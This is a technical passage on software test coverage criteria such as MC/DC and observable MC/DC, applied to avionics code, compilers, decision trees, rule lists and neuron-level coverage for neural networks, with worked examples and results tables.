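The definition, applied literally, requires a second run of the program for every replacement. Whalen and colleagues use an approximation that needs less computation. They attach a tag to each condition's value and follow it through later calculations, dropping it wherever another value masks it. In programs that run in repeated cycles, the tag may stay in memory for several cycles before it reaches an output. The approximation sometimes counts a condition as affecting the output when it doesn't. For example, if a program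 sets its output to 0 whether c is true or false, c's tag still reaches the output.

They compared the two criteria on the four avionics systems and a teaching example that controls a microwave oven, with 250 planted faults in each. These are the median shares of faults found from the outputs alone:

| System | Split, MC/DC | Split, observable MC/DC | Combined, MC/DC | Combined, observable MC/DC |
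|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 3% | 91% | 82% | 88% |
| Display manager 2 | 77% | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Vertical modes | 41% | 98% | 80% | 96% |
| Lateral modes | 55% | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| Microwave | 59% | 93% | 73% | 95% |

Under observable MC/DC, the layout of the program hardly matters any more. The split version of the first display manager needed nine times as many tests (236 against 26), which must explain some of its gain. The split version of the lateral-mode system needed slightly fewer tests (47 against 51), and the system still went from 55% to 95%.

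The main drawback of observable MC/DC is that more of its requirements are impossible to meet. In the combined version of the first display manager, tests could satisfy 98% of the ordinary MC/DC requirements but only 69% of the observable ones. A model checker can prove that the rest are impossible. Engineers without one would have to justify each gap by hand, which is already hard work for ordinary MC/DC.

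### Tests generated only to raise coverage

A company may be tempted to let a tool write all its tests if the tool can achieve full coverage automatically. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues compared tests generated for coverage with random tests of the same total length. They again used the four avionics systems, and added a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station and two parts of a medical infusion pump. The table shows the median share of planted faults that the tests found when only the outputs were checked.

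| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same length | Generated for observable MC/DC | Random, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| Display manager 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% |
| Vertical modes | 59.3% | 78.2% | 97.5% | 77.4% |
| Lateral modes | 79.8% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 90.1% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 2.0% |
| Infusion manager | 31.6% | 11.3% | 43.3% | 12.1% |
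| Infusion alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 58.3% | 15.4% |

Tests built for MC/DC did worse than random tests on all four avionics systems. The MC/DC tests were short and changed few inputs, so they satisfied each requirement without its effect reaching an output. The random tests varied every input and ran for up to ten steps.

The result was the opposite for the other three systems. Large parts of their behavior start only after a particular sequence of events, which random inputs almost never produce, just as they would almost never produce the one useful setting of a 20-condition "and" rule. Even on these systems, the MC/DC tests missed more than half of the faults.

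The infusion pump also had real faults from an early version, seven in the manager and three in the alarm system. In the manager, 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed, compared with 27.3% of the random ones. These figures count failing tests rather than faults found, and one fault can cause most of the failures. In the alarm system, a single start-up fault made nearly every random test fail. Many of the faults were omissions, which a coverage tool cannot list, such as having no way to handle a request to start an infusion that arrives together with a request to cancel it.

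Gay and colleagues also used coverage as a filter. They went through 1,000 random tests in random order and kept each one only if it added coverage. On the avionics systems, sets filtered by MC/DC found between 0.4 and 5.3 percentage points more faults than unfiltered random sets of the same length, though the smallest of these gains could easily be due to chance. On the docking and infusion systems, the filter made little difference because the random tests reached too little of the code.

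This conflicts with the HETE-2 result less than it seems to. Dupuy and Leveson wrote their tests from the specification and used MC/DC to find what was missing, and it was useful for that. It did badly when it was a tool's only target. The negative evidence is also narrower than three separate studies would provide, because all three used the same four Rockwell Collins systems and involved many of the same researchers.

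### What compilers count

The score depends on the compiler as well as the layout of the source code, because the compiler may rearrange the logic again before measurement. GCC works from its own graph of branches, in which each condition has one exit for true and one for false. Kvalsvik explains that GCC computes in advance which earlier conditions each exit masks.

When a program evaluates "(A or B) and (C or D) and E" with A false, B true, C false and D false, the decision is false after four conditions and the program never reaches E. Plain condition coverage would count all four values as covered. But A and B make no difference once C and D are both false, so GCC discards their values when D evaluates to false and counts only "C false" and "D false". Full coverage requires both values of every condition to be counted over the whole set of tests. GCC need not store pairs of tests, because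 in decisions made of "and", "or" and "not", any two tests that cover a condition's two values form a masking pair. GCC keeps one bit for each value, which limits a decision to 32 or 64 conditions, depending on the machine.

Measuring on the branch graph lets one method work for C, C++, D and Rust, but it makes the result depend on optimization. Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization*, compiled the decision "a equals 0 and b equals 0". An optimizing compiler can combine the bits of a and b and check once whether the result is zero, which replaces two branches with one. GCC 15.2 reported four condition outcomes for this decision with optimization off and two at every higher optimization level. Clang 22.1 kept all four, because it inserts its measuring code before the optimizer runs.

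After the merge, one test with both numbers at 0 and another with both at 1 would give full coverage in GCC, but the same two tests achieve only condition/decision coverage on the original line. GCC's report contains no warning about the merge.

Clang avoids the merge, but its result still depends on how the programmer writes the line. When Weiss and Schulz replaced the logical "and" with an equivalent bitwise operation, neither compiler reported the original two-condition requirement. Weiss and Schulz work for Accemic Technologies and use their paper to promote a remedy from a related patent application, but they published the commands and outputs for the compiler tests so that others can repeat them.

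### Covered code that no test checks

Even if the measurement is right and the effect reaches an output, a test can still pass because it doesn't compare that output with anything. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, looked for such cases in eleven open-source Java projects. They studied single branches in compiled code rather than MC/DC. For each branch outcome the developers' tests reached, the study's tool forced the program to take the other branch and reran those tests. An outcome counted as checked only if a test that had passed now failed because of the change.

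The example method decides whether two intervals are adjacent. It returns yes if the first ends where the second starts (A) or the second ends where the first starts (B), and they do not overlap (C). The condition is again "(A or B) and C". The original test checks 0–10 with 10–20, which are adjacent, and 0–10 with 5–20, which are not. In the second case A and B are both false, so the test covers the false outcome of each. But C is also false because the intervals overlap, so the result stays no even if A or B is forced to true.

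Adding the test 0–10 with 15–20 covers no new branch outcome, but it catches both changes, as well as the realistic mistake of typing "at or before" instead of "exactly at" in condition A. MC/DC on the whole expression would have required this test, because A and B both need the case FFT for their pairs. C has no pair. Intervals that touch end to end cannot overlap, so deleting C would not change any answer.

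Across the eleven projects, the tests reached 32,944 of 51,382 branch outcomes. Rahman and colleagues found that reversing the branch made a test fail for 79.8% of the outcomes reached. For another 18.2%, the program took a different path but every test still passed. The remaining 2% gave no clear result. Even among methods with every outcome covered, a third contained at least one outcome that the tests did not check.

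An undetected change does not always point to a bad test. Of the 22 that the team examined closely, eleven needed a different input to be detected, two needed a stronger comparison, eight made no difference to any relevant result, and one was an artifact of the measurement.

The comparison with slicing is relevant to the tags in observable MC/DC. Slicing is an older technique that traces which parts of a program influenced a value that a test compares. Of the outcomes that slicing counted as checked, 19% could be reversed without any test failing, so showing that an outcome influenced a value is weaker evidence that a test checks the outcome than showing that reversing it changes the value.

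Rahman and colleagues tested whether unchecked outcomes matter for other faults by planting separate ones, such as altered arithmetic and return values. Depending on the project, places in the code that relied on an unchecked outcome were 12.4 to 54.7 percentage points more likely to contain a fault that the tests missed. They also switched off the tests' comparisons while still running all the same code. In one project, a library for reading command-line options, the share of planted faults detected fell from 90.6% to 48.6%, while coverage did not change.

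## Finding redundant conditions in learned decision trees and rule lists

A learned decision tree is easier to analyze than the programs in those experiments because all of its logic is in one place and leads to one output. A short calculation can show whether a condition can change the prediction, and for which inputs, without running any tests. The answer depends on whether the calculation covers a single rule or the whole classifier.

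### When a rule changes but the prediction does not

Take the rule "approve if A or B" and a tree that checks A first. The tree has three *leaves*, the endpoints that hold its predictions. Each route from the top to a leaf is a *path*, and each path gives a rule:

- if A, approve;
- if not A and B, approve;
- if not A and not B, reject.

Suppose a tester applies MC/DC to the second rule alone. The rule *fires* (all its conditions hold) for FT and stops firing if either condition changes, which gives TT and FF. These three tests achieve full strict MC/DC. But the first rule approves TT, so changing A only changes which rule approves the applicant. Deleting "not A" from the second rule would not change any prediction.

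A tester could be asking three different things about A:

| Question | Inputs compared | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the second rule's firing depend on A? | FT and TT | Yes, it fires only for FT |
| Does the prediction for applicant FT depend on A? | FT and TT | No, the tree approves both |
| Does the prediction ever depend on A? | FF and TF | Yes, the tree rejects FF and approves TF |

MC/DC on a single rule tests only whether each condition affects that rule. Masking MC/DC can also find conditions that are redundant given the other rules if it is applied to all the approval rules as one decision, "A or (not A and B)". The occurrence "not A" then has no masking pair, because whenever it is false, A is true, which makes the whole decision true regardless of the second half.

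The same holds for any tree. All the paths that lead to one prediction can be joined with "or" into one expression. Replacing a single condition on one of these paths with "false" would delete the path, and no other path handles those inputs. So the only constant that could replace the condition is "true", which amounts to dropping it. A condition is therefore redundant on its path exactly when its occurrence in the joined expression has no masking pair.

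### Prime implicants

An *implicant* of a prediction is a set of conditions that guarantees the prediction whenever they all hold. It is a *prime implicant* if dropping any one of the conditions would remove the guarantee. In the example, "not A and B" is an implicant of approval, but it is not prime because B alone guarantees approval.

Every path in a tree is an implicant of its prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that a tree has no redundant conditions exactly when every path is a prime implicant. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it implies that very few trees are free of redundant conditions, because no two paths apply to the same input and the prime implicants would therefore have to cover every input without overlapping.

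No tree for the loan rule "(A or B) and C" can do that. Rejection has two prime implicants, "not C" (a recent default) and "not A and not B" (neither a high income nor a guarantor). A tree would need both, since only the first covers TTF and only the second covers FFT. But both cover FFF, so they can't both be paths in the same tree. Whatever order the tree checks the conditions in, at least one path will contain a redundant one. In the tree that checks income first, three of the five paths do:

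| Path | Prediction | Conditions that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| High income, no default | approve | both |
| High income, default | reject | default |
| Low income, no guarantor | reject | both |
| Low income, guarantor, no default | approve | guarantor, no default |
| Low income, guarantor, default | reject | default |

The tree may still be well built, since all three conditions are essential and a check that is redundant for one applicant is needed to sort others. But it is a mistake to treat the whole path as the reason for the prediction. A lender who did so would give the last applicant three reasons for the rejection, including having a guarantor, which counts in the applicant's favor.

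Some rules do allow a tree without redundancy. One is "if A then B, otherwise C", and another is "A xor B", where every prediction depends on both conditions.

The number of redundant conditions can grow with the size of the rule. Izza and colleagues consider a rule that joins m conditions with "or". Whichever condition the tree checks first, a true result settles the prediction, and a false result leaves the same problem with one fewer condition. The tree must therefore contain a path on which m − 1 conditions are false and the last is true. The last condition alone guarantees the prediction, so the other m − 1 are redundant.

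They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That is only one meaning of the word, and a reader can still follow every step of a path that is longer than necessary. The result is a stronger argument against the habit of presenting a path as a minimal reason.

### Checking a path

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, gave the first algorithm for finding redundant conditions on a path. The 2022 paper contains a simpler version. It works with *features*, the input quantities that the tree checks, such as income or age:

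1. Choose a path and note its prediction. Let every feature that the path does not check take any value.
2. Choose one feature on the path and let it take any value too.
3. Walk down the tree from the top. Where the tree checks a free feature, follow every branch. Where it checks a fixed feature, follow only the branches that agree with the path.
4. If the walk reaches a different prediction, the feature is needed, so fix it again. Otherwise, leave it free.
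5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature on the path.

The features that are still fixed at the end guarantee the prediction, and none of them can be dropped.

The path "low income, guarantor, default" ends in rejection. When the algorithm frees income, the walk follows both branches at the top. The high-income branch leads through the default check to a rejection, and the low-income branch leads to the original rejection, so income stays free. Freeing the guarantor condition adds the branch for applicants without one, which also ends in rejection. Freeing the default check lets the walk reach an approval, so the algorithm fixes it again, leaving default as the only condition.

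The minimal set found can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. Izza and colleagues found 39 different minimal sets, each with two to four features, for one path with ten checks in a tree trained on the insurance dataset coil2000. Finding one minimal set is quick, but finding the smallest is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

The same reasoning produces independence pairs. If two paths have different predictions and conflict on only one feature, some input satisfies all their other conditions, and changing that feature moves the input from one path to the other. For example, the paths "high income, no default" and "low income, no guarantor" conflict only on income. Applying "no default" and "no guarantor" to both paths gives TFT and FFT, the pair that the loan rule's strict MC/DC tests used for income.

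Conversely, if changing one feature alone can change the prediction, the inputs before and after the change lie on two paths that conflict only on that feature. So comparing every pair of paths with different predictions determines whether the tree ever depends on a feature.

### How often trained trees contain redundant conditions

In their 2020 experiments, Izza and colleagues trained decision trees with two tools. They limited trees to six levels in Interpretable AI (IAI), a commercial package that aims for readable trees. They ran Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), an older tool, with pruning but no depth limit. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees contained at least one redundant feature. The 2020 paper reports these averages for 80 public datasets, but the 2022 paper reports them for 67.

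The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | IAI: paths | IAI: redundant | ITI: paths | ITI: redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 22 | 86% | 29 | 65% |
| Mushrooms | 20 | 80% | 12 | 50% |
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 254 | 69% |
| Spam email | 32 | 37% | 72 | 76% |
| Adult income | 42 | 33% | 255 | 75% |
| Bank marketing | 57 | 5% | 734 | 69% |
| Letter recognition | 64 | 1% | 2,429 | 6% |
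| Handwritten digits | 61 | 0% | 469 | 25% |

The low figures for letters and digits are probably due to the number of possible answers. With 26 letters, dropping a condition is likely to let in at least one other letter, whereas neighboring branches often give the same answer when there are only two possible answers.

Across the 30 datasets the paper lists individually, on average between 9% and 65% of the features in a redundant path were redundant, depending on the tree. Very deep trees had more extreme cases, such as a 40-check path in a thyroid disease tree that needed only five or six features. Some of that excess probably comes from repeated checks of the same feature, which are common in ITI's deeper trees.

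Izza and colleagues also calculated how much of the *feature space*, the set of all possible combinations of feature values, falls on redundant paths. The averages were 20.1% for IAI and 37.7% for ITI, and the highest figure was 98%. The calculation gives every combination equal weight, including ones that are rare or impossible in practice, so these percentages are not shares of real cases.

Better training does not remove redundant conditions. The tools OSDT and GOSDT search for the best possible small tree, yet in four of their published trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths contain redundant conditions, although each tree has only five to nine paths. One of these trees, for tic-tac-toe, has a path that checks five squares, but its prediction is the same whenever X holds both right-hand corners. Those corners do not decide a real game, but they are enough for this tree, which is 83%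 accurate.

The 2022 paper also examines 24 example trees from textbooks and other published work. Every one of them has at least one redundant path.

Removing redundancy from explanations takes very little time. It took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the IAI trees, compared with 70 seconds for training, and 0.29 seconds for the ITI trees.

### Several thresholds on one feature

These percentages probably understate the number of redundant conditions because the algorithm keeps or frees each feature as a whole. A tree may compare one feature with several thresholds, and one of those comparisons can be redundant even when the feature is needed.

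For example, in a published tree for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, one path covers people with two or three prior offenses who are at most 25 years old and have no juvenile crimes. The algorithm drops the condition about juvenile crimes and keeps the number of prior offenses and the age. But the tree makes the same prediction for anyone with more than three prior offenses, so the upper limit of three is redundant as well. Izza and colleagues point this out and leave it for future work. This is the same redundancy as in the "not A and B" example, with "more than three prior offenses" as A.

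Some learning methods remove the simplest redundant conditions themselves. *IMLI* (2020) describes a method that learns rules from one batch of data at a time, so a later batch can add a second threshold for a feature that already has one. If a group joined by "or" contains both "x is at least 3" and "x is at least 5", the method deletes the second, because any x that satisfies it also satisfies the first. The paper proves that the shortened rule is equivalent to the original. The method only handles thresholds that point the same way within one group, so it would miss the upper limit in the reoffending tree, which is redundant because of a different path.

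Coupled thresholds also make tests harder to build. A tester can't set "age above 25" directly and has to choose two ages, one that makes it false and one that makes it true. Ages 25 and 26 work better than 20 and 70, which may have several thresholds between them. The smaller change is more likely to cross only one threshold, so a change in the prediction is probably due to that threshold.

### Rules that hide other rules

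Each rule in a rule list has unwritten conditions, because it applies only if all the earlier rules have failed to fit. Consider this version of the loan rule:

1. If there is a recent default, reject.
2. Otherwise, if income is high, approve.
3. Otherwise, if there is a guarantor, approve.
4. Otherwise, reject.

The second rule's only condition is high income, but a high income does not guarantee approval. The full reason for an approval under this rule is "high income and no default", and "no default" comes from the first rule. If the second rule also included "no default", deleting those words would not change any prediction, but the condition would still belong in the explanation. A condition in a rule list can therefore be removable from the text of a rule and still be needed for the prediction.

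Later rules can mask a change. For example, if an applicant has both a high income and a guarantor and the income drops, the second rule stops firing, but the third fires instead and the list still approves the applicant.

Earlier rules can also make a later one useless. Suppose a list begins with "if A, approve" and continues with "if A and B, reject". Tested alone, the second rule has independence pairs for both conditions. In the list, it never makes a prediction, because the first rule applies to every case where A is true.

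Rule lists can also inherit redundant conditions from trees. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) converts a tree for "(A and B) or (C and D)" into a list by turning each path into a rule. For the input TFTT, the rule that fires has four conditions, but C and D are enough to determine the output.

A *decision set* avoids the unwritten conditions by leaving its rules unordered, though several rules may then fit the same input. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) defines a condition or a rule as redundant if removing it leaves an equivalent decision set. The order of removal matters because two rules may each be redundant only when the other is present, so a program that removes rules one at a time has to check again after each removal.

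An *ensemble* combines the votes of many trees. With three trees and a majority vote, one tree's vote affects the result only if the other two disagree. With 101 trees, the other 100 must be split evenly. An independence pair for a single tree therefore doesn't prove that the ensemble depends on the condition, just as an effect inside a program may never be observable at its output. Changing one feature can also change several votes at once, so the tester has to compare the final predictions. If no tree depends on a feature, the ensemble doesn't either.

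### Pairs that contain impossible inputs

Suppose a tree uses an applicant's age and years of employment, and it gives different predictions for a 20-year-old with two years of employment and a 20-year-old with thirty. The second applicant can't exist, so the pair proves only that the tree's formula depends on years of employment, not that years of employment affect the prediction for any real 20-year-old.

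The same problem affects the search for redundant conditions. When the path-checking algorithm frees a feature, it considers every value, including those that are impossible in combination with the other features' values. It may then keep a condition only because of an input that never occurs. The 2022 paper describes a version of the algorithm that excludes impossible combinations listed by the user. If the list consists of simple if-then rules, the check remains fast.

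Someone still has to write that list and can't simply take it from the training data, because a combination missing from the data may be impossible or just rare. Some impossible combinations are easy to find, though. Izza and colleagues cite two published trees that contain paths with contradictory conditions, which no input can follow and a simple program can remove.

### Coverage criteria made for decision trees

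Silveira, Durelli and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Test Data Selection by Leveraging Decision Tree Structures*, use trees to choose tests for other classifiers. They compare three criteria, the first two of which they had proposed in 2021 in a paper led by Sebastião Santos:

- *Decision tree coverage* requires the tests to reach every leaf.
- *Boundary value analysis* requires values slightly above or slightly below the thresholds along each path.
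- *Decision tree mutation testing* makes small changes to the tree, such as replacing "at most 1.75" with "at least 1.75", and requires tests for which the changed tree gives a different prediction.

They trained a tree on each of 16 datasets and used it to select or create tests. They ran those tests on a *nearest-neighbor classifier*, which gives each new case the most common label among the most similar training examples. For comparison, they measured the classifier's accuracy by ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a tenth of the data for testing.

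| Source of the tests | Mean accuracy of the nearest-neighbor classifier |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 85% |
| Mutation testing | 65% |
| Decision tree coverage | 61% |
| Boundary value analysis | 54% |

Silveira and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of better tests, and all three criteria produced lower accuracy than cross-validation. The difference between boundary values and mutation testing was statistically significant for only one of their four performance measures.

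However, lower accuracy is weak evidence of better tests. Decision tree coverage takes one example from each leaf, even if the leaf holds very few. The tree for one cancer dataset had 1,081 leaves for about 10,000 examples, so many of its leaves probably hold exceptional cases that a nearest-neighbor classifier would likely get wrong. The boundary tests may also contain values that are unlikely to occur in the data. If each boundary test keeps the label of the example it came from, some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

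None of the three criteria is MC/DC. Tests that reach every leaf also take every branch, but they may still lack a pair for some condition, as with the approval tree. In the "A or B" tree, the pair for A needs TF, which decision tree coverage includes only if the program picks that example from the first leaf.

Boundary tests could come closer to MC/DC, because two inputs on either side of a threshold, with all other features fixed, form a strict pair if the tree's predictions differ. But the boundary criterion requires a value on only one side of the threshold and no comparison of predictions across it.

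Mutation testing compares predictions before and after a change to the tree. Reversing the check at one node has the same effect as forcing that condition to its opposite value. If this changes the prediction for an input, the prediction depends on that check for that input, which is close to what observable MC/DC requires. But the reversal affects only that node, while a real change to the input would also affect any later checks of the same feature.

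The mutation results also show a limit of choosing tests from existing data. For the typical dataset, the selected tests detected 79% of the changed trees. The undetected trees included every one in which "at most" had become "less than". The two versions differ only for an input exactly on the threshold. Training usually puts thresholds between the values in the data, so no existing example could reveal the difference.

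### Rules extracted from a network

Testers can apply all of these methods to a neural network if they first express its behavior as rules. They commonly do this by training a decision tree to imitate the network's predictions and then reading the tree's paths as rules. The tree is called a *surrogate*, and its *fidelity* is the share of inputs for which its prediction matches the network's.

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, used this approach on two medical datasets. They extracted 14 rules from a network trained on breast cancer data with 30 measurements per case, and 31 rules for diabetes. Converting the surrogate's paths into rules preserves its conditions and predictions exactly, but the surrogate only approximates the network.

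They define fidelity but report only accuracy, which was 94% for the breast cancer network and 89% for its rules. With two possible answers, the network and the rules disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The network is wrong in 6% of cases and the rules in 11%, so the two disagree in 5% of cases if the rules repeat all the network's errors and in 17% if they share no errors. Fidelity is therefore between 83% and 95%. For diabetes, with accuracies of 77% and 72%, the same calculation puts fidelity between 49% and 95%, so the rules could disagree with the network in about half of cases despite having similar accuracy.

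Alsowail and colleagues then removed rules to see how accuracy changed. Removing one of the breast cancer rules cut accuracy from 89% to 36%. Removing any one of eight others made almost no difference, and removing a group of three raised accuracy to 92%. A different selection method also reached 92%, with only four rules. One of those four was among the eight that had seemed dispensable, so a rule that adds little to the full set can still be useful in a smaller one.

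These experiments measured accuracy against the correct diagnoses, not agreement with the network. Deleting a rule that causes errors makes the rules more accurate, but if the network makes the same errors, the remaining rules describe it less well. Unchanged accuracy on the test cases doesn't prove redundancy in the strict sense either, because the shorter set of rules may give different answers for other inputs.

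An independence pair found in extracted rules is best treated as a candidate to test on the network itself. If the two inputs differ in only one feature and the network's predictions for them also differ, the network depends on that feature. If the predictions are the same, the dependence may exist only in the surrogate. High fidelity between the surrogate and the network can't replace this check, because fidelity is usually measured on ordinary cases, and one input in the pair may be a combination that the tester invented.

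## Versions of the criterion for neural networks

Testers can treat a network's own neurons as conditions and decisions instead of extracting rules from the network. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, were the first to adapt MC/DC this way, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which Huang led. Their main measure looks much like MC/DC but holds much less fixed between the two tests of a pair.

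### Neurons as decisions

In most of the networks that Sun and colleagues study, each neuron applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative weighted sum with 0 and leaves any other sum unchanged. The sum includes a constant called the bias. A neuron's *sign* is negative when its sum is below 0 and positive otherwise.

Each neuron is a decision, and its conditions are the neurons in the layer before it. Sun and colleagues argue that a neuron summarizes the previous layer, and that neurons in deeper layers seem to represent more complex attributes of the input. Tests should therefore show that the simpler attributes affect the more complex ones. Their definitions also allow a group of neurons, called a *feature*, in place of a single neuron.

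A true-or-false condition can change in only one way, but a neuron can change in two:

- A *sign change* means that the neuron has a different sign in each of the two tests.
- A *value change* means that the neuron's sum changes by an amount that the tester considers significant, such as doubling. The tester has to supply this rule.

### The four measures

Combining the two kinds of change gives four measures. The first word in each name refers to the condition neuron and the second to the decision neuron.

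| Measure | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Value-sign | changes value, keeps its sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Sign-value | changes sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps its sign |
| Value-value | changes value, keeps its sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps its sign |

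Coverage is the share of neuron pairs, each made up of a condition neuron and a decision neuron, for which the test set contains two suitable tests:

coverage = (neuron pairs for which some two tests meet the requirement) ÷ (all neuron pairs)

The number of neuron pairs grows quickly with network size. One network in the experiments has hidden layers (those between input and output) of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which gives 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 pairs between hidden layers. Another has five hidden layers of similar size and 22,852 pairs.

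Sign-sign coverage is the version closest to MC/DC. It is also stricter than *neuron coverage*, an earlier measure that only requires each neuron to be active in at least one test. A neuron that changes sign between two tests must be active in one of them, so full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage.

Value-sign coverage has no counterpart in MC/DC. The outcome of a logical decision can't change unless at least one of its conditions changes. In a neural network, a decision neuron's sign can change while all the condition neurons before it keep theirs, because its sign also depends on how large their values are.

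### The published example, worked by hand

Sun and colleagues illustrate the measures with a small network. It has two inputs, x and y, and all its biases are 0. The neurons in the second layer compute these sums:

- n21 = 4x + y
- n22 = −2y
- n23 = y − x

The ReLU then replaces negative sums with 0, and the first neuron in the third layer computes n31 = 2·n21 − 7·n22 + n23.

The example compares the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1):

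| Neuron | At (0.1, 0) | At (0, −1) | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| n21 | 0.4 | −1, output 0 | changes |
| n22 | 0 | 2 | stays positive |
| n23 | −0.1, output 0 | −1, output 0 | stays negative |
| n31 | 0.8 | −14 | changes |

Only n21 changes sign in the second layer, and n31 changes sign in the third, so the two inputs meet the sign-sign requirement for n21 and n31. Sun and colleagues treat such a pair of inputs as evidence that the condition "independently affects the sign of the decision feature".

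But n22 also rises from 0 to 2, and its weight is −7. Changing one value at a time, starting from the first input, separates the two effects:

| Change to the second layer | n31 | Sign of n31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | positive |
| Only n21 falls to 0 | 0 | positive |
| Only n22 rises to 2 | 0.8 − 14 = −13.2 | negative |
| Both | −14 | negative |

The change in n22 is enough by itself to reverse the sign of n31, but the change in n21 is not. If the weight from n21 to n31 were 0.001 instead of 2, n31 would go from 0.0004 to −14 with almost no contribution from n21, and the two inputs would still count as a sign-sign pair.

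The problem is that sign-sign coverage keeps a neuron's sign fixed but not its value, so n22 can take any value from 0 upwards. A strict MC/DC pair would keep n22's value the same. The sign-sign pair is not a masking pair either, because the change in n22 affects the outcome.

In this network, a change in n21 alone can reverse the sign of n31. At (0.3, −0.1), n21 is 1.1 and n31 is 2.2 − 1.4 = 0.8. At (0, −0.1), n21 is 0 and n31 is −1.4. For both inputs, n22 is 0.2 and n23 is 0. The example's conclusion about n21 is therefore true, but the two inputs it uses don't support it.

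The example for sign-value coverage has the same weakness. It uses the inputs (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1) to show that n21 affects n32, which equals 3·n21 + 6·n22 − 5·n23. Between the two inputs, n21 becomes active and n32 falls from 12 to 2.1. However, the rise in n21 from 0 to 0.3 adds 0.9 to n32. The fall comes entirely from n22, which drops from 2 to 0.2 and lowers n32 by 10.8.

In the value-value example, the inputs are (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5). Sun and colleagues list n22 among the conditions that these inputs can cover. The sum for n22 goes from −2 to −1, but its output is 0 both times, so the change cannot have affected the next layer.

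### Generating tests by linear programming

Ordinary images rarely happen to form a suitable pair, so Sun and colleagues generate tests. Their more exact method relies on a property of the ReLU. Once it is known which neurons are active, every value in the network is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The requirements on the new test are then linear equations and inequalities, and a standard technique called *linear programming* can find the nearest input that satisfies them. The method has four steps:

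1. Run the network on an existing input and record the sign of each neuron.
2. Keep all the recorded signs in the layers before the condition neuron, and those of the other neurons in its own layer.
3. Reverse the signs of the condition neuron and the decision neuron.
4. Solve for the input that meets these constraints with the smallest possible change, measured by the largest change to any single pixel.

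In the small network, starting from (0.1, 0), the constraints for n21 and n31 reduce to 4x + y < 0, y < 0 and y < x. The closest solutions change each input by just over 0.08, for example (0.019, −0.081). This is much closer to the starting input than (0, −1), but n22 still causes the sign change. Its output rises from 0 to 0.162, which lowers n31 by 1.134, enough to take it from 0.8 to below zero. No second input could show an independent effect of n21 from this starting point, because n22 and n23 both output 0 there, so switching off n21 alone only lowers n31 to 0.

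A strict version would require the other neurons' outputs to stay the same. This requirement can also be written as linear equations, so the same method could include it, though it would probably find solutions for fewer neuron pairs.

Sun and colleagues write that the method is guaranteed to return a pair whenever one exists, but the guarantee covers only inputs that keep the signs step 2 fixes in all the earlier layers. The sign-sign definition doesn't require those signs to be fixed, so the linear program will miss any suitable input with different signs in those layers. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a neuron pair is impossible to cover.

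In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) built this step into a loop. *Concolic* testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and solving equations about it. For a given decision neuron, the tool looks for an existing test in which one of the condition neurons has a sum close to 0, since a small change may reverse its sign. It then solves for a new input and adds it to the test set if it is close enough to a labeled example. The loop ends when the tool has met or abandoned every requirement.

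### Generating tests by gradient search

Linear programs become too slow for networks with millions of neurons, so Sun and colleagues also use a search based on *gradients*, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output. The search starts with an altered copy of an image from the dataset. If too many other neurons have changed sign, it moves the copy back towards the original. If the other neurons are as required but the chosen two have not both changed, it moves the copy further away. It adjusts the step size as it goes and stops if it has not succeeded after a set number of steps.

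This search is faster but may fail. It makes its first altered copy with the *fast gradient sign method*, a technique for fooling networks. That matters for the results because Sun and colleagues judge their tests by how often they fool the network.

### What counts as a failed test

The generated images have no labels, so a nearby labeled image serves as the oracle. If a generated image is within a chosen distance of a correctly labeled one, the network should give both the same label. If the labels differ, the generated image is an *adversarial example*, a slightly altered input that changes the network's answer.

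This oracle works for changes too small for a person to notice. It can't show whether the network responds correctly to a change that should alter the answer, such as adding a pedestrian to a street scene.

It also reverses the role of the outcome in MC/DC, where the two tests of a pair must produce different outcomes. In a sign-sign pair, the decision neuron must change sign, but the network's final answer is supposed to stay the same, and a change counts as a fault. So a pair can count towards coverage without giving evidence that the condition affects the prediction.

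### Results on small networks

Sun and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The networks had three to five hidden layers with 21 to 99 neurons each, and all were at least 97% accurate. They generated the tests with linear programming, and each linear program took less than a second.

| Measure | Coverage across the ten networks | Adversarial share of test pairs |
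|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

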